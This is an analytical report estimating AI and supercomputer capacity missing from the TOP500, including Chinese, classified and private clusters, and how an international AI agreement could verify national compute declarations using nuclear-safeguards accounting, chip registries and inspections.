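| Method | What it bounds | Can it locate a site? | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Rough ceiling on installed chips from the companies it covers | No | From 15% too low to 80% too high against disclosures |
| Electricity | Ceiling for one site, for a given chip | No, the site must already be known | More than fivefold if the chip is unknown |
| Satellite images and permits | Rough floor for a country, from the sites found so far | Yes | Power within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, computing capacity less certain |

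For China, the lower and upper estimates of compute are far apart. Epoch AI's estimates for Zhangbei, Horinger and Wuhu, three of the largest Chinese sites it has identified, add up to 264,000 H100-equivalents, while the chip count for the end of 2025 was already about 1.8 million. Most of the difference must be chips at other sites, chips in storage, or errors in the chip count. Satellite images can narrow the gap only as analysts identify more buildings, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, a range that includes LineShine at 42 megawatts.

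The methods also share data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI uses chip sales to decide which chips a building contains, but it estimates how many chips xAI owns from the company's data centres. It tries to avoid circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of each dataset. The most valuable checks have come from outside Epoch AI, when Nvidia and Amazon disclosed how many chips they had sold or installed. Huawei has made no comparable disclosure, so nobody has checked the chip count for China this way.

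## How much computing capacity the TOP500 leaves out

By middle estimates, the TOP500 leaves out about ten times as much computing capacity as it lists when measured in 64-bit arithmetic, and more than 50 times as much when measured in H100-equivalents. Private AI clusters make up nearly all of the missing capacity by either measure.

Each group below has a low, a middle and a high value. The low values count only the better-documented capacity, and the high values include machines and chips that may not exist or may not be running. These limits are judgements with no stated probability.

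All the 64-bit estimates are HPL speeds, so they can be compared directly with the 19.57 exaflop/s that ServerNews gives for the whole November 2026 list.

### Chinese supercomputers

The low estimate is 2.1 exaflop/s. It counts only OceanLight, at 1.10 exaflop/s, and Tianhe-3, at 0.95 exaflop/s, which are the lowest HPL speeds that research papers support.

The middle estimate comes from China's Top 100 list of November 2026, where machines from undisclosed developers supply about 3.5 exaflop/s. It assumes that the list's two anonymous exascale machines, which together supply 2.5 exaflop/s, are Tianhe-3 and OceanLight.

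If the two anonymous machines are new, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 must be added to the list's 3.5 exaflop/s. At the fastest speeds the papers support, 1.20 and 1.31 exaflop/s, they raise the total to the high estimate of 6.0 exaflop/s. Some of the anonymous machines may belong to companies rather than the state, which would change their group but not the overall total.

The conversion to H100-equivalents is easiest to follow with LineShine, which no longer counts as missing. Dongarra gives each of its 22,680 nodes a 16-bit peak of 482.4 teraflop/s, so

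$$\frac{22{,}680 \times 482.4\ \text{teraflop/s}}{989\ \text{teraflop/s}} = \frac{10.94\ \text{exaflop/s}}{989\ \text{teraflop/s}} \approx 11{,}060\ \text{H100-equivalents}.$$

*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* gives OceanLight's 16-bit peak as 55.3 teraflop/s per chip. The 107,520 chips that Liu and colleagues used therefore have a combined peak of 5.95 exaflop/s.

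Han and colleagues give a 64-bit peak of 1.6 exaflop/s for Tianhe-3 but no 16-bit speed. The chips in LineShine, OceanLight and Fugaku are all four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, so the same ratio is a reasonable guess for Tianhe-3.

| Machine | 64-bit peak (exaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.74 | 10.94 | 11,060 |
| OceanLight | 1.49 | 5.95 | 6,010 |
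| Tianhe-3 | 1.60 | 6.40 (assumed ratio) | 6,470 |
| **Total** | **5.8** | **23.3** | **about 23,500** |

Colossus had a 16-bit peak of 200 exaflop/s in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is nearly nine times the combined peak of China's three best-known exascale supercomputers. Colossus 2, today's largest site, has more than 60 times their combined capacity. Even Huawei's Horinger site, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, has more than three times the AI capacity of the three supercomputers combined.

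For the machines still missing from the TOP500, the three values in H100-equivalents are:

- **Low, 7,000.** OceanLight has only the 102,400 nodes described in the flame simulation paper. Tianhe-3 has 110,000 chips that are no faster at 16 bits than at 64.
- **Middle, 18,000.** OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are as in the table. The four smaller anonymous machines on China's 2024 list, with a combined 64-bit peak of 1.41 exaflop/s, are four times as fast at 16 bits and add 5,700.
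- **High, 91,000.** The two anonymous exascale machines are new and use GPUs, with as much 16-bit capacity for each exaflop/s of HPL speed as Microsoft's Eagle. That makes them equivalent to 65,000 H100s. Three of the smaller machines also use GPUs and add 11,000, while OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and the 488-petaflop/s Sunway machine supply the other 15,000.

The high case is possible because Zhou and colleagues ran their atomic-force model on an unidentified exascale system with about 45,000 GPU accelerators. The AI capacity of the two anonymous machines therefore depends more on their chip type than on their exact HPL scores.

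### Classified machines

The NSA's computing centre at Fort Meade is the only site with enough public information for a calculation. The earlier ceiling of 3.66 exaflop/s for the site's 60 megawatts used El Capitan's listed energy efficiency, which implies that El Capitan drew about 30 megawatts during HPL. Dongarra puts El Capitan's power at 36 megawatts, which would lower the ceiling to 3.0 exaflop/s.

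The low estimate of 0.4 exaflop/s assumes that the NSA uses half the centre's power for supercomputers as efficient as Livermore's Sierra. The middle estimate of 1.5 exaflop/s is close to the results of the power and HPE contract examples, but those examples rely on guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence.

The high estimate of 7.3 exaflop/s assumes that the centre has as much capacity as the higher ceiling allows, and adds the same amount again for other agencies and countries. No public evidence supports the added amount. Even the high estimate could be too low if China or Russia has a large classified machine that outsiders don't know about.

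El Capitan has about 25,000 H100-equivalents for each exaflop/s of HPL speed. At that rate, the estimates convert to 10,000, 37,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents. They don't include secret work on rented cloud hardware, but those chips already belong in the count of company clusters.

### Private AI clusters

Eagle scored 39 teraflop/s on HPL for each of its H100s. At that rate, about 75 H100s would be enough for last place on the November list, and almost every AI data centre has a machine that large. If all their owners submitted results, they would push most of the current 500 off the list by raising the entry threshold. The estimate here covers all the missing capacity, which is more than a complete list of 500 machines could hold.

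The middle estimate in H100-equivalents takes three steps:

1. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they sold another 25 million in 2026.
2. Chips need time to reach a data centre and start work. With a delay of four months, which Epoch AI assumed for Huawei's chips, those running in early December 2026 are the ones sold by early August, or about 32 million.
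3. Companies owned 80% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' survey, which probably undercounted them. A share of 90% gives 29 million.

The second step relies on an extrapolation that implies worldwide sales of about 6.8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Recent shipments suggest that this figure isn't far too high. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Google's TPUs alone supplied two million of those H100-equivalents after Broadcom's shipments doubled in three months.

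The low and high values assume that the chip count is off by as much as the largest errors found when companies later disclosed the true number. The low value is 14 million, which assumes that the 32 million figure is 80% too high and that companies own only 80% of the chips. The high value is 41 million, which assumes that the figure is 15% too low, that it omits another 10% from smaller chip makers, and that companies own all the chips it includes.

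Converting these numbers to 64-bit speed is harder because newer AI chips do relatively little 64-bit arithmetic. According to TOP500, El Capitan is 9.2 times as fast on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP as on the 64-bit HPL, and the ratio is 24.4 for SoftBank's newer CHIE-4. Google designed its TPUs for short number formats, so they would be of little use for HPL.

The low estimate therefore counts only the four million Hopper chips that, by Jensen Huang's account, Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. If companies own 80% and each chip performs as in Eagle, their HPL speed is

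$$4{,}000{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 39\ \text{teraflop/s} \approx 125\ \text{exaflop/s}.$$

That is more than six times the total speed of the TOP500, without a single chip from Google, Amazon or AMD.

The middle estimate adds Huang's three million Blackwell chips. Nvidia rates the B200, a Blackwell chip, at about 40 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 67 for the H100. At Eagle's efficiency, each B200 would contribute about 23 teraflop/s. Assuming a company share of 90%, the two generations together reach about 200 exaflop/s. This estimate counts all the Blackwell chips as B200s, although some are a later version with hardly any 64-bit speed, but it also leaves out everything sold since October 2025.

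Applying Eagle's rate to all 41 million H100-equivalents in the high case gives 1,600 exaflop/s. The true figure must be far lower because much of that capacity is TPUs and newer Nvidia chips, but calculating a tighter upper bound would require knowing the exact mix.

### The gap in both units

| Missing group | HPL speed in exaflop/s (low / middle / high) | H100-equivalents (low / middle / high) |
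|---|---|---|
| Chinese supercomputers | 2.1 / 3.5 / 6.0 | 7,000 / 18,000 / 91,000 |
| Classified machines | 0.4 / 1.5 / 7.3 | 10,000 / 37,000 / 180,000 |
| Private AI clusters | 125 / 200 / 1,600 | 14 / 29 / 41 million |
| *All listed machines, for comparison* | *19.57* | *probably under 500,000* |

The last entry applies Eagle's rate to the whole TOP500, which gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Some newer machines, such as CHIE-4, have more AI capacity relative to their HPL scores than Eagle, but several of the largest have much less. LineShine has about 5,000 H100-equivalents per exaflop/s of HPL speed, a fifth of Eagle's rate.

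Chinese supercomputers rank above classified machines in the middle column for 64-bit speed, but have only half their capacity in H100-equivalents. The ranges overlap, so either group could rank higher in either unit. The reversal is clearer between individual machines. OceanLight is about twice as fast as Eagle on HPL but has less than half its AI capacity.

Private clusters are the largest known omission in both units, but their 64-bit speed is mostly hypothetical because their owners bought the chips to train and run AI models and seldom use them for simulations. A count of the computers available for climate models or weapons physics would exclude most of these clusters. China's unlisted machines would then be the largest known omission, equal to 18% of the TOP500's total speed.

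The missing supercomputers barely matter for counting AI compute. The middle estimate for China's missing supercomputers is about 0.06% of the estimate for private clusters. Even the high value, 91,000 H100-equivalents, is a small fraction of the uncertainty about how many chips companies own.

### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing", its term for AI capacity. According to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026), it reached 2,592 exaflop/s at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. CGTN (2026) specifies that the March figure is in 16-bit arithmetic, so the recent figures convert directly into H100-equivalents.

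| Date | Official total (exaflop/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.9 million |
| August 2025 | 780 | 0.8 million |
| End of 2024 | 90 | uncertain number format |

*China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (闫, 2026) gives the June figure, and *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (Xinhua, 2025) gives the August 2025 figure.

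The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) attributes a figure of 90 exaflop/s for 2024 to the industry ministry. This figure almost certainly belongs to a different series from the 780 exaflop/s, so a growth rate calculated from the two would be meaningless. Growth from 90 to 780 in eight months would be nearly ninefold, whereas a 146% annual rate gives less than a doubling over that time. Officials may have switched from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds or started to count more sites.

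*2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2026), IDC's assessment of China's AI computing power, forecasts a similar total of 2,576.5 exaflop/s for 2026, up 87.9%, and 10,524.3 exaflop/s for 2030. IDC published the report with the server maker Inspur, according to 赵's *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (2026). The official figure had passed IDC's 2026 forecast by September, so either IDC's forecast was too low or the two figures count somewhat different things.

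Such totals make the TOP500 look very incomplete. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the March total with the list two months before LineShine joined it, but noted that the two are not directly comparable. A factor of 6,000 implies that China's listed machines had about 0.3 exaflop/s, but this figure is measured 64-bit speed, whereas the official total is in 16-bit arithmetic.

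LineShine shows how much of the discrepancy comes from the units. The September total is about 1,180 times LineShine's HPL score of 2.198 exaflop/s. In the official unit, LineShine has 10.94 exaflop/s, and the total is 237 times as large. The official figure is higher than the HPL score because LineShine runs four times as fast with shorter numbers, and because its theoretical peak is 24% above its measured speed. The units matter more for a machine with dedicated AI chips. For example, Eagle's 16-bit peak is 25 times its HPL score.

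Idle capacity explains much less. 闫 reports that China's computing facilities had a utilisation rate of 71.4% in June 2026. Even if the rest did no work, leaving it out would reduce the total by less than a third. Officials present the totals as existing capacity, but they don't explain in the announcements how they treat unfinished sites or chips that have been delivered but not switched on. According to CGTN, a national monitoring platform had connected 1,370 of the 1,880 exaflop/s in March, so officials could observe about 73% of the capacity they reported.

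Most of the remaining difference consists of real AI clusters that nobody has entered in the TOP500. Xinhua counts 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A site with 10,000 of Huawei's 910C chips would have about 7,600 H100-equivalents, more than OceanLight has. With 10,000 Nvidia H20s, it would have only about 1,500, so the total depends on which chips the sites use as well as on the number of sites.

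Outside estimates of the chip supply support the official order of magnitude. IDC's growth rate implies 1,371 exaflop/s for 2025, and interpolating the official series between September 2025 and March 2026 gives about 1,400 for the end of 2025. Both equal about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply between 1.1 and 1.2 million from legal imports and Chinese factories, and about 1.8 million including smuggled chips. The official total lies between these estimates, as it would if it included some smuggled chips. But it could also leave out all the smuggled chips and overstate the capacity of the others, for instance if some operators reported the speeds that chip makers advertise for sparse calculations, which are double the ordinary speeds.

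According to The Star, the US government publishes no equivalent national total, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways.

### How long LineShine would need for 10^26 operations

A machine with little AI capacity by current standards can still train a powerful model if its owner is willing to wait. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a common measure of its size, and 10^26 is a threshold that regulators and companies often use. Developers commonly achieve around 40% of theoretical speed on large Nvidia clusters. At that rate LineShine would need

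$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10.94\times 10^{18}\ \text{per second}} \approx 2.29\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

which is 265 days, or about nine months. Colossus, as it was in March 2025, would need two weeks, and Colossus 2 about two days.

That amount of computing has recently proved more significant than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published training data from Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in algorithms.

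IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that some models had used far less than 10^26 and that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure also includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text.

The statement covers only "most" models, so the largest may have needed more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks this is likely for the Mythos and Fable models and considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. LineShine would need more than two years for a run of that size, even at 40% of its peak.

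LineShine may not reach 40%. Nobody has published a large language-model training run on it, and the closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' satellite-image model. The table applies different measured speeds to the full machine.

| Basis for the speed | Share of 16-bit peak | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP result, 7.92 exaflop/s | 72% | 5 months |
| Typical rate on Nvidia clusters | 40% | 9 months |
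| Satellite-image model, without communication and reading data | 22% | 16 months |
| Satellite-image model, complete training step | 15.7% | 22 months |

The HPL-MxP result is too optimistic for this purpose because the benchmark consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit the processor well. Dongarra also reports that programs can use more than 40% of the capacity of LineShine's matrix units, but that figure is for individual operations, and a full training run also spends time moving data between nodes.

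The lowest rate may be too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues timed only ten steps on a new machine whose software is still improving quickly. Dongarra describes a method that computes attention, one of the main operations in a language model, an average of 13.6 times as fast as the best earlier method. A team that spent months preparing a long run could probably do better than 15.7%, but there is no evidence yet that it could reach 40%. A fair range is therefore 9 to 22 months. This does not account for hardware failures or for the scientists who would lose access to the machine during the run.

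Smaller training runs are much more practical. McCandlish says that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers start at 10^25. LineShine could perform 10^25 operations in 26 days at 40% of its peak speed, or in 67 days at 15.7%. OceanLight has a little over half of LineShine's 16-bit speed and would need 49 days at 40% of its peak.

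However, developers need computing capacity for more than the final training run. The algorithms that let Anthropic stay below 10^26 came from research that also used computers, and McCandlish still calls computing resources an important basis for AI development. A state with only LineShine could finish one such run in a year or two, but it would need other machines for the experiments required to make the run worthwhile.

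## Checking a country's declaration of its computing capacity

An agreement to limit AI training would require knowing how much computing capacity each state has. Under the usual proposal, each state declares its capacity and others check the declaration. Inspectors would check whether the declared machines match the state's description (correctness) and whether the state has left any out (completeness). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants.

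### What the TOP500 can confirm

An HPL result sets a minimum size for a machine but not a maximum, because an operator may leave some of the hardware out of the run. The core count in the TOP500 entry for China's LineShine implies 45,360 LX2 processors. If China declared half as many, the entry would contradict the declaration, because 22,680 of these processors have a theoretical peak of 1.37 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, and LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL.

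Comparing a declaration with the TOP500 only partly checks whether it is correct. The same operator probably supplies the figures for both, so the same false number could appear in each. The list also doesn't include 16-bit speed. Inspectors can calculate it for LineShine because they know the processor, but the anonymous government entries often give less information.

The TOP500 is almost useless for checking whether a declaration is complete. It would show that a state had left out a listed machine, but a state has little reason to omit a machine it has already advertised. China could declare only its 18 listed machines, and nothing on the TOP500 would contradict it. China's own Top 100 list would be more helpful because it includes two anonymous exascale scores. Inspectors could ask which declared machines produced those scores, and an unsatisfactory answer would be grounds for further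 questions.

Whether a declaration is complete also depends on the agreement's wording. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, but it covers only AI accelerators and leaves general-purpose processors for later research. LineShine's LX2 is a general-purpose processor, so under a treaty with the same scope, China could leave LineShine out without breaking any rule. Defining the covered hardware by its 16-bit speed would avoid this problem.

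A declaration also needs more detail than the national totals that China already publishes, because inspectors can't check a total such as 2,592 exaflop/s on its own. They need the location, chip model and number of chips for each site, as well as a rule for counting capacity that a country's companies rent abroad.

### How nuclear inspectors decide that something is missing

IAEA inspectors face a similar problem at plants that handle plutonium as a powder or a liquid. They can't count it, so they measure it and keep accounts. At the end of each period they calculate

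$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

The answer is rarely zero, even when a plant's operator is honest, because every measurement contains some error. Inspectors therefore need a rule for deciding when a shortfall is too large to be an accident.

They start with the false alarms they are willing to accept. If the errors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, an honest plant will show a shortfall of more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time, so they set the alarm at that level. A real loss of exactly that size would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

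$$\text{detectable loss} = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma = 3.29\,\sigma,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the accounts.

Both percentages are conventions. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, advisers gave the IAEA numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the rule in 1990 to the large Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. Assuming a measurement error of 1% and one full stocktaking a year, Miller found that a loss would have to reach 246 kilograms to be detected, more than 30 times the IAEA's goal.

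Miller's result implies that about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium pass through the plant each year, with a standard deviation of about 75 kilograms. At that accuracy, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time if 8 kilograms were missing, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

### The same rule applied to AI chips

For chips, inspectors would compare the declaration with an estimate of the stock based on production and trade. Suppose they estimate a country's stock at one million H100-equivalents, with a standard deviation of 15%. The smallest gap they could expect to detect is

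$$3.29 \times 0.15 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 494{,}000\ \text{H100-equivalents}.$$

The country could therefore leave out almost half its capacity before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing.

"Within 15%" can also mean that most estimates fall within 15% of the truth, which implies a smaller standard deviation. The table shows how much this difference matters and how accurate an estimate would have to be to reveal one missing LineShine.

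| Accuracy of the estimate | Standard deviation | Detectable gap (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 15% | 150,000 | 494,000 |
| Within 15% in 90% of cases | 91,000 | 300,000 |
| Within 15% in 95% of cases | 77,000 | 252,000 |
| Standard deviation of 1%, as assumed for Rokkasho | 10,000 | 33,000 |
| Standard deviation of 0.34% | 3,400 | 11,000 |

LineShine's 11,060 H100-equivalents equal 0.07 of a standard deviation in the first row. If China omitted the machine from its declaration, the alarm would go off 5.8% of the time instead of 5%. Even with an error of 1%, omitting it would trigger the alarm only about 30% of the time.

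The same weakness appears in a method that Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* uses to illustrate nuclear losses. The method compares how likely a measured shortfall is if something is missing with how likely it is if nothing is missing. A measured shortfall of exactly one LineShine would be 1.003 times as likely if the machine were missing as if nothing were, which is practically no evidence of a missing machine. If the shortfall and the suspected loss were both 494,000, the ratio would be about 220.

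China's real figures are less certain than those in the example. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If that range covers 90% of the possibilities, the detectable gap equals its width, about 1.3 million, or more than 70% of the estimated national stock of 1.8 million. This is only approximate because the rule assumes symmetrical errors. China's official series implies a stock of about 1.4 million at the end of 2025, 400,000 less than Epoch AI's estimate. That gap is about one standard deviation, which is too small to detect under the rule.

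Repeating the estimate every year would not make it much more accurate, because the largest errors come from a few assumptions that each new estimate would repeat, such as the share of smuggling that the authorities detect.

### When the accounts don't balance

A large gap doesn't prove that a state has cheated. Lyman describes a Japanese plant at Tokai that made plutonium fuel and had 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for by 1994. Powder had stuck to the equipment, and the instruments for measuring it in place had an error of about 15%, which was too large for the IAEA to rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator shut the plant, cleaned or replaced the equipment at a cost of $100 million, and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kilograms.

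Accounting can also be slow to reveal a real loss. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing 190 kilograms of plutonium into a sealed part of the building. The first sign of the leak was an anomaly that the staff responsible for the accounts noticed eight months after it began. None of the plant's safety instruments had given a warning by then.

Chips could be missing from national accounts for equally innocent reasons. The Nvidia H200s in storage in Hong Kong, for example, would leave a large gap between sales and installed capacity that a visit to the warehouses could explain.

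Baker and colleagues therefore propose responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then concentrate on the site, organisation or staff in question. If doubts remained, they could request more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the state switch off some clusters during the investigation. The Tokai dispute lasted for years, which suggests that an agreement should set a deadline for each stage.

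### Why one site can reveal more than a national total

A satellite image of LineShine's building might show whether the machine is missing from a country's declaration, which a national total can't. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, and at Epoch AI's usual accuracy, estimates of its power would mostly fall between 30 and 59 megawatts. That range is wide, but even at the low end, inspectors would have found a large building that the state had to explain. They could check whether it was on the declared list without knowing the country's total capacity.

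The chance of finding something also rises with the number of undeclared sites. Suppose a country has left out five machines the size of LineShine, and inspectors have an even chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that they find at least one is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%.$$

In national accounts with a standard deviation of 15%, the same five machines would trigger the alarm about 10% of the time. The even chance is only illustrative, and the searches might not be independent in practice, but the difference is large enough to remain under less favourable assumptions.

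Research papers can also provide evidence about a single machine. If China's declaration listed nothing like the unnamed GPU system that Zhou and colleagues used, inspectors could ask China specifically about that system. Papers about OceanLight by its users would be just as useful.

This kind of evidence can prove that a declaration is incomplete, but not that it is complete. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if inspectors know what it would have found. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that searches remain mostly effective down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely partly on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every example above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better,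 and that a state trying to hide a site might succeed even above the limit.

The number of data centres above 10 megawatts is also small enough for inspectors to manage. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and many of those would look like ordinary commercial premises from outside.

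Scientific supercomputers are easier to find than their AI capacity suggests. LineShine needs nearly four kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt for an AI data centre. A search that can find an AI data centre with 10,000 H100s should therefore be able to find a machine like LineShine with a capacity of about 2,500 H100-equivalents.

### Registries and inspections

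Most verification proposals try to avoid national estimates by tracking individual chips. Inspectors can count chips, unlike plutonium in a pipe. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a registry of chip locations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check a country's declaration without new technology. States report which data centres hold AI chips, count the chips and keep a register of owners and locations. Inspectors then visit the sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If occasional visits seem insufficient, cameras can monitor whether chips leave the building. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in under a year, but estimate that secure chips able to report their own location would take at least two.

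Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest giving each chip a unique identifier that inspectors could compare with the declared inventory. The IAEA already uses numbered seals on nuclear material this way.

Random samples are surprisingly powerful. Suppose a state has registered a million chips, but 11,060 of them are not where the register places them. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 1.1% chance of being absent, and the number of checks *n* needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one absence satisfies

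$$1 - (1 - 0.01106)^n \ge 0.95, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 270.$$

Checking 270 chips would therefore be as effective as estimating the whole national stock to within about a third of a percent. But the sample must come from the entire register, and inspectors must be able to reach any chip on it.

The number of visits allowed could limit inspections more than the number of chips to check. Wasil and colleagues point to New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year. China says it has 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would need almost three years to visit each site once. If they chose sites at random, each site would have a 35% chance of a visit in a given year.

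Checking a sample of chips from the register can show whether their entries are correct, but it can't reveal chips that nobody registered. Scher and Thiergart propose solving this by registering chips at the factory, since fewer than 20 plants in the world make the most advanced ones. They consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began.

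That first search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners (both figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips). They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified sites for only 15% of the total, although it was looking just for large sites.

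Sales and customs data don't include processors such as the LX2, so factory records would have to cover them too. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting chip factories to find out what kinds of chips they make and how many, though one supercomputer's processors are only a small part of a large factory's output.

Workers are another source of information about undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues list those who would know about one, including builders, maintenance and security staff, equipment suppliers and purchasing clerks. They propose protected channels for whistleblowers and regular interviews, but they don't know how well these would work against a state with loyal staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also have national authorities use sales records and interview data-centre technicians.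 It would require owners to report any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and LineShine is about 700 times that size.

Other recent research leaves undeclared machines aside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all data entering and leaving a declared cluster, so that its operator can later prove what the cluster was doing, but it explicitly excludes undeclared clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes inspectors will know about the large clusters but accepts that small secret data centres might go undetected. It argues that a violator would still want to use the large clusters because they hold most of the computing power.

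Baker and colleagues observe that a violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so an agreement is only about as reliable as its weakest check. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include no measures for finding hidden capacity. If an agreement simply caps how much computing power a state may own, Baker and colleagues think the only check needed after the state's declaration is finding undeclared clusters.

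Nuclear inspectors have not fully solved the problem of undeclared activities either. In the 1990s the IAEA gained wider rights of access through the Additional Protocol, which states sign in addition to their basic inspection agreement. Lyman reports that the agency's director of safeguards conceded that these powers could not guarantee finding all undeclared activities. States therefore still rely on their own intelligence. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the United States and the Soviet Union verified their first few nuclear arms treaties only by such national means, including satellites.

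### Secret government machines

States would be most reluctant to declare the computers they use for intelligence and weapons work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less secure. An agreement could exempt these computers, accept a sealed declaration of them, or give inspectors limited access.

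An agreement could exempt classified machines from declaration, and nuclear agreements provide precedents. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for permitted military uses such as submarine reactors, and the American version of the Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. An exemption would protect secrets completely and make it easier for the major powers to join. It would also cover little of today's capacity if the middle estimate of 37,000 H100-equivalents for classified machines is about right.

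The exempt capacity is already enough to perform 10^26 operations in 79 days at 40% of peak speed, and it could grow without outsiders knowing. Harack and colleagues design their proposals assuming that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI and that future treaties may have to cover those uses. Capping the exemption would limit the risk, but inspectors would need a way to check that the country stayed under the cap.

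A state could write down its secret sites and their capacity, and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the entry, but the state can't later change the entry without changing its fingerprint. If outsiders discovered a secret computing centre, they could ask the state to reveal the matching entry. A state that had declared the site could prove it without revealing any others. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses the same principle to record a cluster's data traffic.

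The method suits states that distrust one another, because they disclose nothing until somebody has a specific question. It also makes evidence about single sites more valuable, since inspectors can use each site they discover to test the whole declaration. However, a sealed total can be false or incomplete, and nobody will know until they find a site by other means. A state might also refuse to open an entry, so the agreement would have to specify how to treat a refusal.

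The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member state to request an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. Under its rules on "managed access", the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment, logging off computers or letting inspectors choose only a few rooms at random. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. The Additional Protocol also lets a state protect sensitive information if the IAEA can still do what it needs to rule out undeclared nuclear activity.

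Counting chips is well suited to managed access because inspectors don't need to see any programs or data. They could do much of the work with the screens switched off, for example by counting cabinets, checking a few identifiers and reading the electricity meter.

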